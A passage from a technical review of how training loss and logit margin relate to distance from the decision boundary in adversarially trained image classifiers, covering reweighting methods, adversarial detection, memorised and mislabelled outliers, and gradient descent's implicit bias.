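Replacing the margin with the loss could matter most on CIFAR-100. With a hundred classes, the margin implied by the loss can be up to 4.6 below the logit margin, compared with 2.2 for ten classes. In the CIFAR-100 networks, the cutoff that catches 95% of non-robust images is a logit margin between 1.4 and 3.4. If an image has several wrong classes with logits close to the highest wrong one, its implied margin could therefore fall below its logit margin by more than the cutoff, and a robust image would look non-robust. How often this happens depends on how many such classes images typically have, which these experiments didn't measure.

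Unlike the logit margin, the loss also depends on the label. This can matter even on training images, because adversarially trained networks don't always fit them. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with a budget of 16/255 hardly reached zero error on its unperturbed training images.

The relation may also differ between training images and test images. In the same paper, a wide residual network with standard adversarial training had 52.0% accuracy on test images under PGD at its best checkpoint but 46.7% at its last. In a ResNet-18, the number of training images whose classification PGD failed to change kept growing late in training. Training images may therefore be farther from the boundary than test images, unlike in the ordinarily trained networks described earlier. The pseudo-margin provides some reassurance,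 since a mapping from features to distance fitted on training images also worked on test images.

At most, these results support the claim that training loss probably ranks correctly classified images by robustness fairly well in a typical adversarially trained network with few classes. Nobody appears to have measured this directly.

### Flagging fragile predictions

The margin is most useful for judging single images, since it takes one forward pass and needs no label. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 images are non-robust. For the CIFAR-10 network with the fewest false alarms, a cutoff that catches 4,750 of the non-robust images also flags 663 robust ones. For DI0, a cutoff with the same sensitivity would flag 4,128 robust images, so there would be little reason to use the margin.

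Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the margin to flag images for a stronger attack or formal verification. A flagged image may still be classified correctly, and an unflagged image isn't guaranteed to be robust.

Each network needs its own cutoff. Among the strongly consistent CIFAR-10 networks, the cutoff that catches 95% of non-robust images ranges from 1.2 to 11.0. Part of this variation probably comes from the arbitrary scale of the logits.

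### Estimating robust accuracy from a few attacks

Ngnawé and colleagues also use the margin to estimate a network's robust accuracy without attacking the whole test set. They attack a random subset, choose the margin cutoff that best reproduces the subset's robust accuracy, and then count the correctly classified images above that cutoff across the full test set. With 500 attacked images, the estimates were close to the published values for the strongly consistent networks but poor for DI0 and XU80. With 300, the average error was below 2 percentage points in most cases.

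A simpler method is to ignore the margin and report the robust accuracy of the attacked subset. If a network's true robust accuracy is 50%, a random sample of 300 images has an average error of about 2.3 points from sampling alone. At 30%, it is about 2.1 points. The margin therefore seems to improve the estimate only modestly, and most of the reduction in computation comes from attacking fewer images.

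A few hundred attacks are also enough to check whether a network is margin-consistent. With 500 images, the standard error of $\tau$ is about 0.03 or less, so it is easy to tell 0.28 from 0.75. This check should come before using the margin on a new network.

### Weighting examples by their estimated distance

Some adversarial training methods estimate each example's distance to the decision boundary and give more weight to the closer ones. The rationale is that a network has limited capacity, so training should concentrate on those examples.

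*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* introduced a method called GAIRAT, which estimates distance by the number of PGD steps $\kappa$ needed to change the prediction. If PGD takes at most $K$ steps, one of its weight functions is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, an image that the model misclassifies after three PGD steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that takes seven has a weight of 0.02. If PGD fails, the weight is 0.00005, so the image has almost no effect on training. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that GAIRAT then rescales the weights to average 1 and keeps them equal early in training, when the estimated distances aren't yet useful.

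Training could instead weight examples by their loss, which takes less computation. Ordinary training already does something similar, because examples with low loss have small gradients and hardly affect the update. The GAIRAT paper argues that this stops working well in adversarial training because of a "blocking effect", in which a network trained on high-loss perturbations learns to prevent them, so the loss becomes less useful for telling important examples from unimportant ones. The paper's main experiments don't compare GAIRAT with a version weighted by loss, so they don't test this argument directly.

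In GAIRAT's first results, a wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 52.0% to 57.8%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.8%. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that GAIRAT was vulnerable to an attack that rescales the logits. Rescaling changes the loss gradients that guide the attack without changing any predictions.

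Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, criticized counting the steps an attack needs to succeed, because the count has only a few possible values and depends on the attack's path. For one image, ordinary PGD had not succeeded after 50 steps, but a version with momentum and a better step size succeeded at step 15. GAIRAT would have treated this vulnerable image as safe.

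Their alternative, MAIL, uses the probability of the correct class minus the largest other probability. They can compute this probability margin on either the original image or the perturbed one. They compared several methods on CIFAR-10 over five runs each, and the table gives the average accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and under AutoAttack.

| Method | Source of the weights | ResNet-18: PGD | ResNet-18: AutoAttack | Wide ResNet: PGD | Wide ResNet: AutoAttack |
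|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Equal weights | 48.9% | 44.9% | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| GAIRAT | Attack steps | 54.8% | 33.4% | 58.7% | 40.3% |
| MAIL | Probability margin | 55.3% | 44.2% | 58.9% | 47.1% |
| TRADES | Equal weights | 52.7% | 48.1% | 54.9% | 53.4% |
| MAIL with TRADES | Probability margin | 53.7% | 50.6% | 57.4% | 53.9% |
| MART | Confidence on the original image | 53.5% | 48.4% | 55.6% | 51.4% |

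GAIRAT's gains under PGD turned into losses of 8 to 12 points under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues suggest that its gradients had become uninformative, so PGD missed existing adversarial perturbations. Training had increased the number of steps PGD needed without moving the decision boundary correspondingly farther from the images. Even according to the GAIRAT paper, the method doesn't perform equally well against all attacks.

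MAIL avoids most of this damage, but when added to standard adversarial training it is still slightly worse than equal weights under AutoAttack. Combined with TRADES, it gains 2.5 points on ResNet-18 and 0.5 on the wide network. The strength of the weighting may partly explain the difference. In the settings Wang and colleagues used, the largest possible weight is more than a million times the smallest for standard adversarial training, but only about seven times for TRADES.

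The version of MAIL that uses original images is the closest to weighting by ordinary loss. With two classes, the probability margin is $2e^{-\ell} - 1$, so ranking examples by margin is equivalent to ranking them by loss. On ResNet-18, this version's accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.3% with standard adversarial training, compared with 44.9% for equal weights, and 49.5% with TRADES, compared with 48.1%. MART also computes its weights from the original images, but it adds a penalty similar to the one in TRADES, which may explain its advantage over standard adversarial training. On the wide network, MART does no better than plain TRADES.

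Distance estimates can also help choose which images to attack during training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* chooses them using the augmentation score described earlier instead of loss, entropy or margin, and reports comparable or higher robust accuracy while attacking only 20% to 30% of the images in each batch. This supports measuring local sensitivity, but it doesn't show that loss is a poor way to rank images by distance, because the most useful images to train on may not be the closest to the boundary.

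### Does checking nearby inputs add information?

If the margin misses differences in slope, measuring how the output changes around an image should help. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a version of this idea on networks that they don't describe as adversarially trained. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by 2 degrees or blurring it slightly. Their consistency score combined the share of predictions that stayed the same with the change in confidence. They mainly used the score to predict whether the network was correct, which is different from predicting how far the image is from the boundary.

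On unaltered test data, the consistency score was worse than ordinary confidence in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with pretrained features, the probability of ranking a correct prediction above an incorrect one was 0.82 for consistency and 0.88 for confidence, even though the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Their explanation starts with an inequality. If an alteration changes the logits by a vector $\Delta$ and changes the prediction, the original logit margin satisfies

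$$m \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

The prediction therefore changes only if the margin is small or the logits change a lot. The margin is already known, so consistency can help only if the size of the logit change adds information. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change separated correct from incorrect predictions with a score of only 0.515, barely better than guessing.

In the convolutional networks, they also found a rank correlation of only −0.02 between the size of the logit change and the margin, which bears more directly on distance. Under these mild alterations, outputs were therefore no more sensitive for images with larger margins, and the predictions that changed were mostly for images with small margins. This may not hold for adversarial perturbations, because an attack looks for the worst direction instead of a typical one.

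The inequality also leads to a guarantee that takes little computation. Kalita and Singh alter a set of unlabelled images, record $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest logit change for each, and use a high percentile of these values as a cutoff. They then certify new images whose margins exceed it. With the cutoff set to allow at most a 5% chance that an image is certified and still changes class, the worst of 84 runs had a rate of 0.3%. But the method certified only 23% of images on average, and 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers only the six alterations and new images from the same source, not adversarial perturbations.

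Consistency did help when noise made the network's confidence misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, it predicted errors better than the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. But adding consistency to a predictor based on confidence barely helped unless the predictor's training data included labelled images with similar noise.

### Attackers who know the score

Finding images that are vulnerable to attack is different from finding images that someone has already attacked, but the two are connected. If a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the prediction, removing it changes the prediction back, so the attacked image is also within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. If a network were margin-consistent on every possible input, the cutoff for $\varepsilon$ would therefore flag every such attacked image.

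Ngnawé and colleagues found that the adversarial images from their distance measurements mostly had margins well below the cutoff, which would have flagged 99% of them in every network they list. But FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation, so its images lie almost on the boundary, where margins are close to zero. An attacker with a larger budget can push images further past the boundary, where margins are larger.

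Even a standard attack makes an ordinarily trained network confident in the wrong class. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, which has this effect because it keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed. At a budget of 8/255, an attacked image had lower confidence than a random clean image only 2.3% of the time, so treating high confidence as a sign of safety would have favoured the attacked images.

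Adversarially trained networks should be harder to exploit this way, but an attacker who knows the cutoff can search for a wrong prediction with a large margin. This amounts to looking for exceptions to margin consistency. A high correlation on test images doesn't show that such exceptions are rare among all possible images. Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs to future research. They cite Tramèr's 2022 result that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

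Certified bounds can avoid this problem. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) derives attack-detection guarantees from robustness guarantees. These guarantees improve when training enlarges the margins on clean images, so adversarial training can strengthen them.

The consistency score resists a standard attack better than confidence does. At 8/255, it ranked clean images above attacked ones 73% of the time. Kalita and Singh then tested four of the networks against an attacker who knows the score and adds a term to the attack that rewards stable predictions. With a moderate weight on stability, the attack still changed 86% of predictions, and the detection score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. With a heavy weight, the detection score fell to 0.05, so the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but the attack changed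 only 9% of predictions. This attacker could rarely change a prediction while making the image look stable, though Kalita and Singh didn't test stronger attacks of this kind.

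## Which examples break the pattern?

Some examples are much closer to the decision boundary, or much farther from it, than their loss predicts. Researchers can find them by fitting the typical relation between implied margin and measured distance, then looking for examples far from the fitted curve. Knowing whether an example is closer or farther than expected narrows down the cause.

| Cause | Distance compared with what the loss suggests | Test |
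|---|---|---|
| The network memorised the example | Too short | Retrain without it, and inspect its label |
| Several rival classes are close | Too long | Use the logit margin instead of the implied margin |
| The network misclassifies the example | Too long, if the error is confident | Compare the prediction with the label |
| The attack missed a smaller perturbation | Too long | Run a second attack |

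An attack can only overestimate an example's distance to the decision boundary, so a failed attack never explains why an example seems too close. Checking the label against the prediction and calculating the logit margin should come first because they take very little computation, while retraining takes the most. Some outliers will remain after every test because the margin falls unusually steeply or slowly around them.

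### Memorised examples

A network can fit a training example by using patterns that it shares with other examples, or by memorising its label. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, use a memorisation value to tell these apart:

$$\text{mem}(x) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with } x) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without } x)$$

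If all 20 networks trained with an image classify it correctly, but only 3 of 20 trained without it do, the image's memorisation value is 0.85. About 40% of CIFAR-100's training images have a value above 0.15, the cutoff Xu and colleagues use for "atypical" images. That is far too many for all to be outliers, so a high value makes memorisation only a possible explanation.

Memorisation could give an image a low loss even if it is close to the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network has fitted a mislabelled image and a correctly labelled image of the same true class, and the two are a distance $D$ apart. The straight line between them must cross the decision boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most $D$, but $D$ doesn't limit how low their losses can be. If $D = 1$, both losses could be 0.0025, yet at least one image would be within 0.5 of the boundary. In the linear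 model with a weight norm of 2, an example with the same loss was at a distance of 3.

This limit matters mostly for near-duplicates. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.1 in every colour value are 5.5 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, over thirty times the average perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

Fitting unusual images may also make the network steeper. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss throughout training. They adversarially trained one ResNet-18 on the 10,000 easiest images and another on the 10,000 hardest. At a budget of 8/255, their estimated upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 39 times as large for the network trained on the hardest images. But this bounds the steepest slope anywhere, so it doesn't show how steep the network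 is around the hard images.

Evidence from ordinary training is indirect. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* tracked which Fashion-MNIST training images a convolutional network misclassified in each epoch. Most had also been misclassified in the epoch before, which suggests that the boundary moves gradually towards these images and eventually passes them. A newly fitted image would then be just on the correct side, where its loss is still high, so it fits the usual pattern. It becomes an outlier only if its loss later falls without a matching increase in its distance from the boundary. The study didn't measure whether this happens.

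In adversarially trained networks, memorised images can be far from the decision boundary. Xu and colleagues trained two residual networks on CIFAR-100 with PGD, and both classified nearly all the atypical training images correctly. About 80% of these images withstood a PGD attack at 8/255 in the smaller network, and nearly 100% did in the larger one.

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a wide residual network on this data with TRADES. Although the network could only have memorised these labels, it still predicted them for 99.6% of the images under a ten-step PGD attack. Standard adversarial training failed to converge on the same labels, so the result depends on the training method.

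However, adversarial training doesn't always fit atypical images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes experiments in which the training images that only ordinarily trained networks fitted were more atypical than others. These images have a high loss in the adversarially trained networks, so they are errors there rather than low-loss outliers.

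### Mislabelled or just unusual?

A high memorisation value doesn't show that a label is wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a CIFAR-100 image that is correctly labelled "plate" but looks like an apple. Someone therefore has to inspect the images, and two methods can help choose which ones.

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 ResNet18 networks, each on a random 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, so each image was missing from the training data of about 25 networks. This takes much less computation than retraining separately for each image. They then compared each image's prediction depth (the layer by which the network's prediction has effectively settled) in networks that had trained on it and networks that hadn't.

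| Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Type of image | Examples among birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight that look like aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabelled images belong in the second row, because held-out networks quickly and confidently predict a class other than the label. The third row may be a better place to look for memorised images with a low training loss. Test images with a low prediction depth tend to have a large logit margin. If the same is true of training images, the ostriches should have low losses once the network has trained on them.

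Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, needed only one training run. Hard images and mislabelled images both tend to have high loss and low confidence, and both tend to be learned late. To separate the two, Forouzesh and Thiran built datasets with five levels of hardness and five levels of label noise. One of their three ways to make an image harder was to move it towards the decision boundary of a pretrained network. This agrees with the usual pattern, because it treats closeness to the boundary as a source of hardness, and hardness as a source of high loss.

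Their score measures how far an image's features are from the average features of its labelled class when accuracy first reaches 50% during training. It was the only score they compared that rose with label noise but not with hardness. Combining it with the image's accuracy over all of training worked best for filtering out mislabelled images while keeping hard ones.

An example's loss also depends on when it is measured. When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the labels, the network at first treated the mislabelled images as their original classes and learned the new labels only later. The same image can therefore have a high loss at an early checkpoint, when the network gets its label wrong, and a low loss at a later one, after the network has memorised it.

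### Several close rivals

As in a linear classifier, several close competing classes can raise an example's loss without moving it closer to the decision boundary. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 5 and each of the other nine a logit of 2. The loss is 0.37, compared with 0.049 if there were only one other class.

The logit margin is 3 whether an example has one close rival class or nine equally close ones, but the implied margin falls from 3 to 0.8. If an outlier returns to the fitted relation when the logit margin replaces the implied margin, its several close rivals explain the deviation. With ten classes, this correction can't exceed 2.2, so a larger discrepancy needs another explanation. An image that resembles just one other class may be ambiguous, but it has only one close rival, so its loss isn't inflated in this way.

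### Misclassified examples

In a linear model, a confident error breaks the pattern because it has a high loss but is far from the decision boundary. In real networks, however, errors tend to be closer. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* measured distance to a change in prediction and found that misclassified images were, on average, significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, after both ordinary and adversarial training. The average error therefore fits the usual pattern of high loss and short distance. The networks were small, and the DeepFool distances are only upper bounds on the true distances.

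In the same study, the networks usually gave high confidence to both correct and incorrect predictions. Using the logit margin instead of the loss may therefore make misclassified examples seem farther from the decision boundary than they are.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) suggests why misclassified examples might be close to a decision boundary. The task was to decide whether curves in computer-generated images crossed themselves, so the true boundary between the classes was known. About 53% of misclassified images were very near the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. However, the study measured these distances in a latent space (a compact numerical description of each image), and a network's own boundary can differ from the true one.

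A confident error may also have a wrong label. Recomputing the loss with the corrected label tests this without retraining. In the earlier five-example model, the confident error is 3.5 units from the boundary. Correcting its label would lower its loss from 3.53 to 0.03, the usual loss at that distance.

### Failed attacks

Attacks can often fail when the attacker sees only the predicted class. HopSkipJump, one such attack, starts from an image with a different prediction and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) reports that the usual version of HopSkipJump failed to find the best distance for more than half of the images, because the result depended heavily on the random starting image. A version that first tried every target class, then continued with the closest, succeeded on almost all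 of the images.

Attacks that use gradients can also miss nearby decision boundaries. A common approach is to minimise the loss for a wrong label within a distance limit. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found examples for which this approach returned an image much farther from the original than necessary.

A second attack should therefore differ from the first, for example by targeting each class in turn. If it finds a much smaller perturbation, the outlier was at least partly a measurement error. If several different attacks find similarly long distances, the distance is more likely to be real.

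Rerunning the attack only on outliers biases the result. It shortens distances that don't fit the loss pattern but leaves equally large errors uncorrected when they happen to fit, which artificially strengthens the correlation. The second attack should also cover ordinary examples, ideally all of them.

### Averaging over several networks

Another kind of outlier can appear when researchers average each example's loss over several trained networks. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure*, assume that an example's output margin follows a bell curve across networks trained on different random datasets. If the bell curve has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss is $e^{-\text{margin}}$, the average loss is

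$$e^{-\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

An example with $\mu = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ has an average loss of 0.056. An example with $\mu = 4$ and $\sigma = 2$ has a larger average margin but a higher average loss, 0.135, because the few networks with small or negative margins contribute most of that loss.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with ResNet32 networks on CIFAR-10, average margin and average error were negatively related for most examples, but not all. Their margin is a gap between outputs, so the experiment doesn't test whether distance in input space behaves the same way.

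Within a single two-class network, the margin determines the loss exactly, so the variance across networks can't explain an outlier. Averaging the logarithm of the loss removes the variance term, because the logarithm of $e^{-\text{margin}}$ is minus the margin.

### Do different networks share their outliers?

Training examples that are hard for one network are mostly hard for others too. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, then ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. Kendall's correlation between the rankings was 0.85, which means that 92.5% of pairs were in the same order in both. The correlation was 0.78, or 89% of pairs, between a WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network) and a ResNet-18. Many of the images with the highest losses were hard to recognise, and Dong and colleagues suspect that some are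 mislabelled.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They ranked images by their average loss under attack and expressed each rank as a percentile between 0 and 1. An image's percentile differed by only 0.03 to 0.04 on average between ResNet-18 and a 34-layer wide residual network, and by just under 0.02 between repeated runs of the same network. Two unrelated rankings would differ by 0.33 on average, though Liu and colleagues give 0.375.

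The kind of training mattered more than the architecture. The average difference between ordinary loss in ordinary training and loss under PGD in adversarial training was 0.17, about half of what chance would produce. An image that is hard in ordinary training is therefore not always hard under attack. The exact size of this effect is uncertain, because repeated PGD runs differed by 0.09 in this comparison but by less than 0.02 in the comparison between architectures.

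These studies show that networks share hard examples, but hard examples aren't necessarily outliers, since one with a high loss and a short distance fits the pattern. Nobody appears to have tested whether networks share outliers. To do so, researchers would need to divide each example's implied margin by its measured distance in two networks and correlate the ratios.

Whether the same examples break the pattern in different networks probably depends on why they break it. Baldock and colleagues' networks made consistent predictions for images that look like a different class, so outliers of this type may recur across networks. Predictions for ambiguous images varied with the random seed, so an ambiguous image might be an outlier in one network but not in another.

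### Do training examples deviate more than held-out ones?

In adversarially trained networks, training images are much harder to attack than held-out images, even among images the network classifies correctly. In Dong and colleagues' experiments using TRADES with true labels and no regularisation, PGD failed against 99.9% of correctly classified training images, compared with 48% of correctly classified test images.

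The difference is especially large for atypical images. In Xu and colleagues' ResNet18, about 80% of atypical training images withstood the attack. Atypical test images are those that the network classifies correctly mainly because it memorised a similar training image. The attack reduced accuracy on these from nearly 40% to about 10%, so only around a quarter of the correctly classified ones withstood it.

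In ordinarily trained networks, training and held-out images seem to differ little. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) compared confidence, gradient sizes and distance to the decision boundary on both sets, using many architectures and datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. The networks behaved mostly alike on the two sets. The only considerable difference was between correctly classified and misclassified images.

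Some privacy research seems to disagree. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) treats a long distance to the decision boundary as a sign that an image was in the training set, and *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (2025) says this method performs very well when only predicted classes are available. But the 2020 paper sets the distance to zero for misclassified images, and networks misclassify more held-out images than training images, so part of the difference in distance comes from the difference in accuracy.

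These results don't show whether training images deviate more than held-out images from the relation between loss and distance. Training images in an adversarially trained network have lower losses and longer distances, so they could lie on the same curve as held-out images. To test this directly, researchers could train pairs of networks on opposite halves of a dataset. Each image would then be a training example for one network and a held-out example for the other, and researchers could compare its distances at similar implied margins.

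### When to remove an outlier

Removing an example from the analysis is justified if its distance cannot be measured correctly, even with further attacks, or if its image file is corrupted. The reason should come from the attack's log or the file itself, and the same rule should apply to examples that fit the pattern.

It is harder to decide whether to exclude mislabelled examples. If a study covers only correctly labelled images, researchers can exclude mislabelled ones, provided they check the labels of all examples or of a random sample. Checking just the outliers would remove only the mislabelled examples that weaken the correlation. If the aim is to find fragile examples in a real dataset, the mislabelled ones should stay, since real datasets contain them.

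Memorised examples should also stay in the analysis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training images have a loss below 0.01, and 5 of those 50 are very close to the decision boundary. Excluding the 5 as "memorised" would make low loss look like a guarantee of robustness, even though one in ten of the low-loss images is not robust. A study that excludes examples can report the correlation both with and without them.

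Removing examples from the *training set* changes the network, and therefore every other example's distance from the decision boundary. When Xu and colleagues removed every atypical image before adversarial training, accuracy under attack on typical test images rose from 44% to 52%. These changes also make it harder to learn about one outlier by retraining, since removing many images at once may move the boundary around it for unrelated reasons.

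## Does lowering the training loss make examples more robust?

Even if low-loss examples in a trained network tend to be far from the decision boundary, lowering the loss further through more training does not necessarily move the boundary away from them. The correlation is between different examples in one finished model, so it doesn't establish how the distance from a given example to the boundary changes as the weights change. All the examples can get closer to the boundary during training even if their ranking by loss matches their ranking by distance at every epoch.

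### Lower loss with the same boundary

Doubling the weights and the bias of a two-class linear classifier turns $w \cdot x + b$ into $2(w \cdot x + b)$. The new expression is zero at exactly the same inputs, so the decision boundary and every distance stay the same. But every logit margin doubles, which lowers the loss of every correctly classified example. For the earlier five examples, at distances 1 to 5, two doublings have this effect:

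| Weight norm | Loss at distance 1 | Loss at distance 5 | Average loss of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.0067 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.000045 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.000000002 | 0.0037 |

The average loss falls by 96%, but no example becomes harder to attack. Larger weights increase the loss on misclassified examples. For the confident error 3.5 units from the boundary, the loss rises from 3.53 at a norm of 1 to 7.00 at a norm of 2. Larger weights therefore reduce the average loss only if few or no examples are misclassified.

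The loss can also fall while the decision boundary moves closer to an example. An example at distance 1.5 from the boundary has a loss of 0.049 if the weight norm is 2. If further training raises the norm to 10 but reduces the distance to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.0067.

Losses from different models or epochs therefore can't be compared without accounting for the weight scale, which is also why pooling epochs distorts a fit. In a two-class linear model, dividing the margin implied by the loss by the weight norm corrects for this scale. A deep network has a different slope around each example, so no single number can correct all the losses, and the distances have to be measured again at each checkpoint.

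Some measures of robustness also depend on the scale of the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, define "adversarial damage" as the average increase in loss under an attack of a fixed size. They point out that rescaling all the weights changes the cross-entropy, and therefore the damage, without changing any classification. Rescaling doesn't affect their other measure, "adversarial vulnerability", which is the share of inputs whose predicted class an attack of that size can change.

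### When a lower loss does mean a larger distance

Tanay and Griffin worked out when minimising the loss of a linear classifier increases distance. As described earlier, the loss is nearly linear in signed distance when the weight norm is small. Averaging over the training set gives

$$\text{average loss} \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|\,\bar d$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean signed distance, which counts misclassified examples as negative. At a fixed small norm, the only way to lower the average loss is to raise the mean distance. When the norm is large, correctly classified examples contribute almost nothing, and the average loss is approximately $\|w\|$ times the "error distance", which is the average distance by which examples are on the wrong side. Minimising the loss then mostly means fitting the remaining errors.

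Lowering the training loss and increasing robustness can favour different boundaries. Suppose one of ten training examples has the wrong label. Boundary A leaves that example 0.5 units on the wrong side and is 3 units from each of the other nine. Boundary B classifies all ten as labelled but is only 0.3 units from each.

| Boundary | Mean signed distance | Average loss, norm 0.1 | Average loss, norm 20 |
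|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.678 | 0.0025 |

The boundary with the lower loss is more robust when the weights are small but less robust when they are large. With large weights, the lower loss comes from fitting one bad label at the expense of the other nine examples.

Tanay and Griffin consider the usual way to control the norm of the weights during training, which is to add a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the average loss. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller.

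They also show what the boundary does as the weights grow. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. If the classes are equally common and their averages are a distance $D$ apart, the mean signed distance is

$$\bar d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D\cos\theta$$

If $D = 6$, the mean distance is 3 when the weight vector points along that line, 1.5 when it is 60 degrees from the line, and 0.26 when it is 85 degrees from it. Fitting the last few errors tends to tilt the boundary towards directions in which the images vary little.

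Tanay and Griffin tested this on every pair of MNIST digits using support vector machines, which here are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. This loss behaves like cross-entropy at very small and very large norms. For each pair, they trained 81 classifiers on 3,000 images per class, each with a different penalty strength. Training error was lowest with a weak penalty, test error was lowest with an intermediate one, and mean distance was highest with a strong one.

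However, a classifier can have a high mean distance and still perform poorly. Shifting the boundary towards one class moves it away from the other by the same amount, so the mean doesn't depend on the bias. With the strongest penalty, some boundaries were so badly placed that both training and test errors were very high.

They then trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten digits. The copy with a penalty 1,000 times stronger had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other, and fooling it took larger $\ell_2$ perturbations. They rescaled the logits so that both copies had the same median confidence, which removed the effect of weight scale from the comparison. But they attacked only one image of each digit, and they report that in their experience the penalty helps less as models become more nonlinear.

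### Does gradient descent find the most distant boundary?

In theory, longer training should improve robustness even when the weights are large. Once a linear classifier makes no training errors, its loss is approximately the sum of $e^{-\|w\|d}$ over the examples, where $d$ is an example's distance from the boundary. When $\|w\| = 20$, an example at distance 1 contributes about 485 million times as much as one at distance 2. Lowering the loss further without increasing the norm therefore requires moving the boundary away from the nearest examples.

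Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if the training data are linearly separable and gradient descent minimises the cross-entropy in small enough steps, a linear classifier's weights grow without limit but their direction converges. They converge to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

This is the best theoretical support for the idea that lowering the loss makes examples more robust, but it concerns only the smallest distance from any training example to the boundary. Other examples can get closer to the boundary during training. The limit can also take very long to reach, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss and the weight norm grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

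The bias also affects which boundary gradient descent converges to. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) points out that gradient descent treats the bias as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1. The limit therefore minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, subject to every example having a logit margin of at least 1 on the correct side, whereas the boundary farthest from the examples minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone under the same constraint.

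Gradient descent can drive the training loss to zero and still leave the boundary about five times closer to the examples than necessary. For example, take two training points, one from each class, at (9, 1) and (11, 1). The boundary farthest from both is the vertical line $x_1 = 10$, which is 1 unit from each. Weights of (1, 0) and a bias of −10 produce this boundary and give the points scores of −1 and 1, with $\|w\|^2 + b^2 = 101$. Weights of (1, −5) and a bias of −5 give the same scores, but $\|w\|^2 + b^2$ is only 51. Gradient descent converges to this second solution, whose boundary is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.196, from each point.

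Nar and colleagues prove a general bound. Suppose that all the training points have the same coordinate $\Delta_k$ in each of several perpendicular directions, as both points here have a second coordinate of 1. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible smallest distance. Let $B$ be the bias that gradient descent converges to, scaled so that the closest scores from opposite classes differ by 2. The smallest distance is then at most

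$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

In the example, $\gamma = 1$, $B = -5$ and $\Delta = 1$, so the bound is exactly 0.196.

They argue that the distance is more likely to be poor when the data occupy fewer dimensions, because there are then more terms in the sum. But $B$ is not fixed, and it shrinks as the sum grows. Changing the second coordinate of both points shows the effect:

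| Shared second coordinate | Bias | Distance from each point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 1 |
| 1 | −5 | 0.196 |
| 10 | −0.099 | 0.71 |
| 100 | −0.001 | 0.995 |

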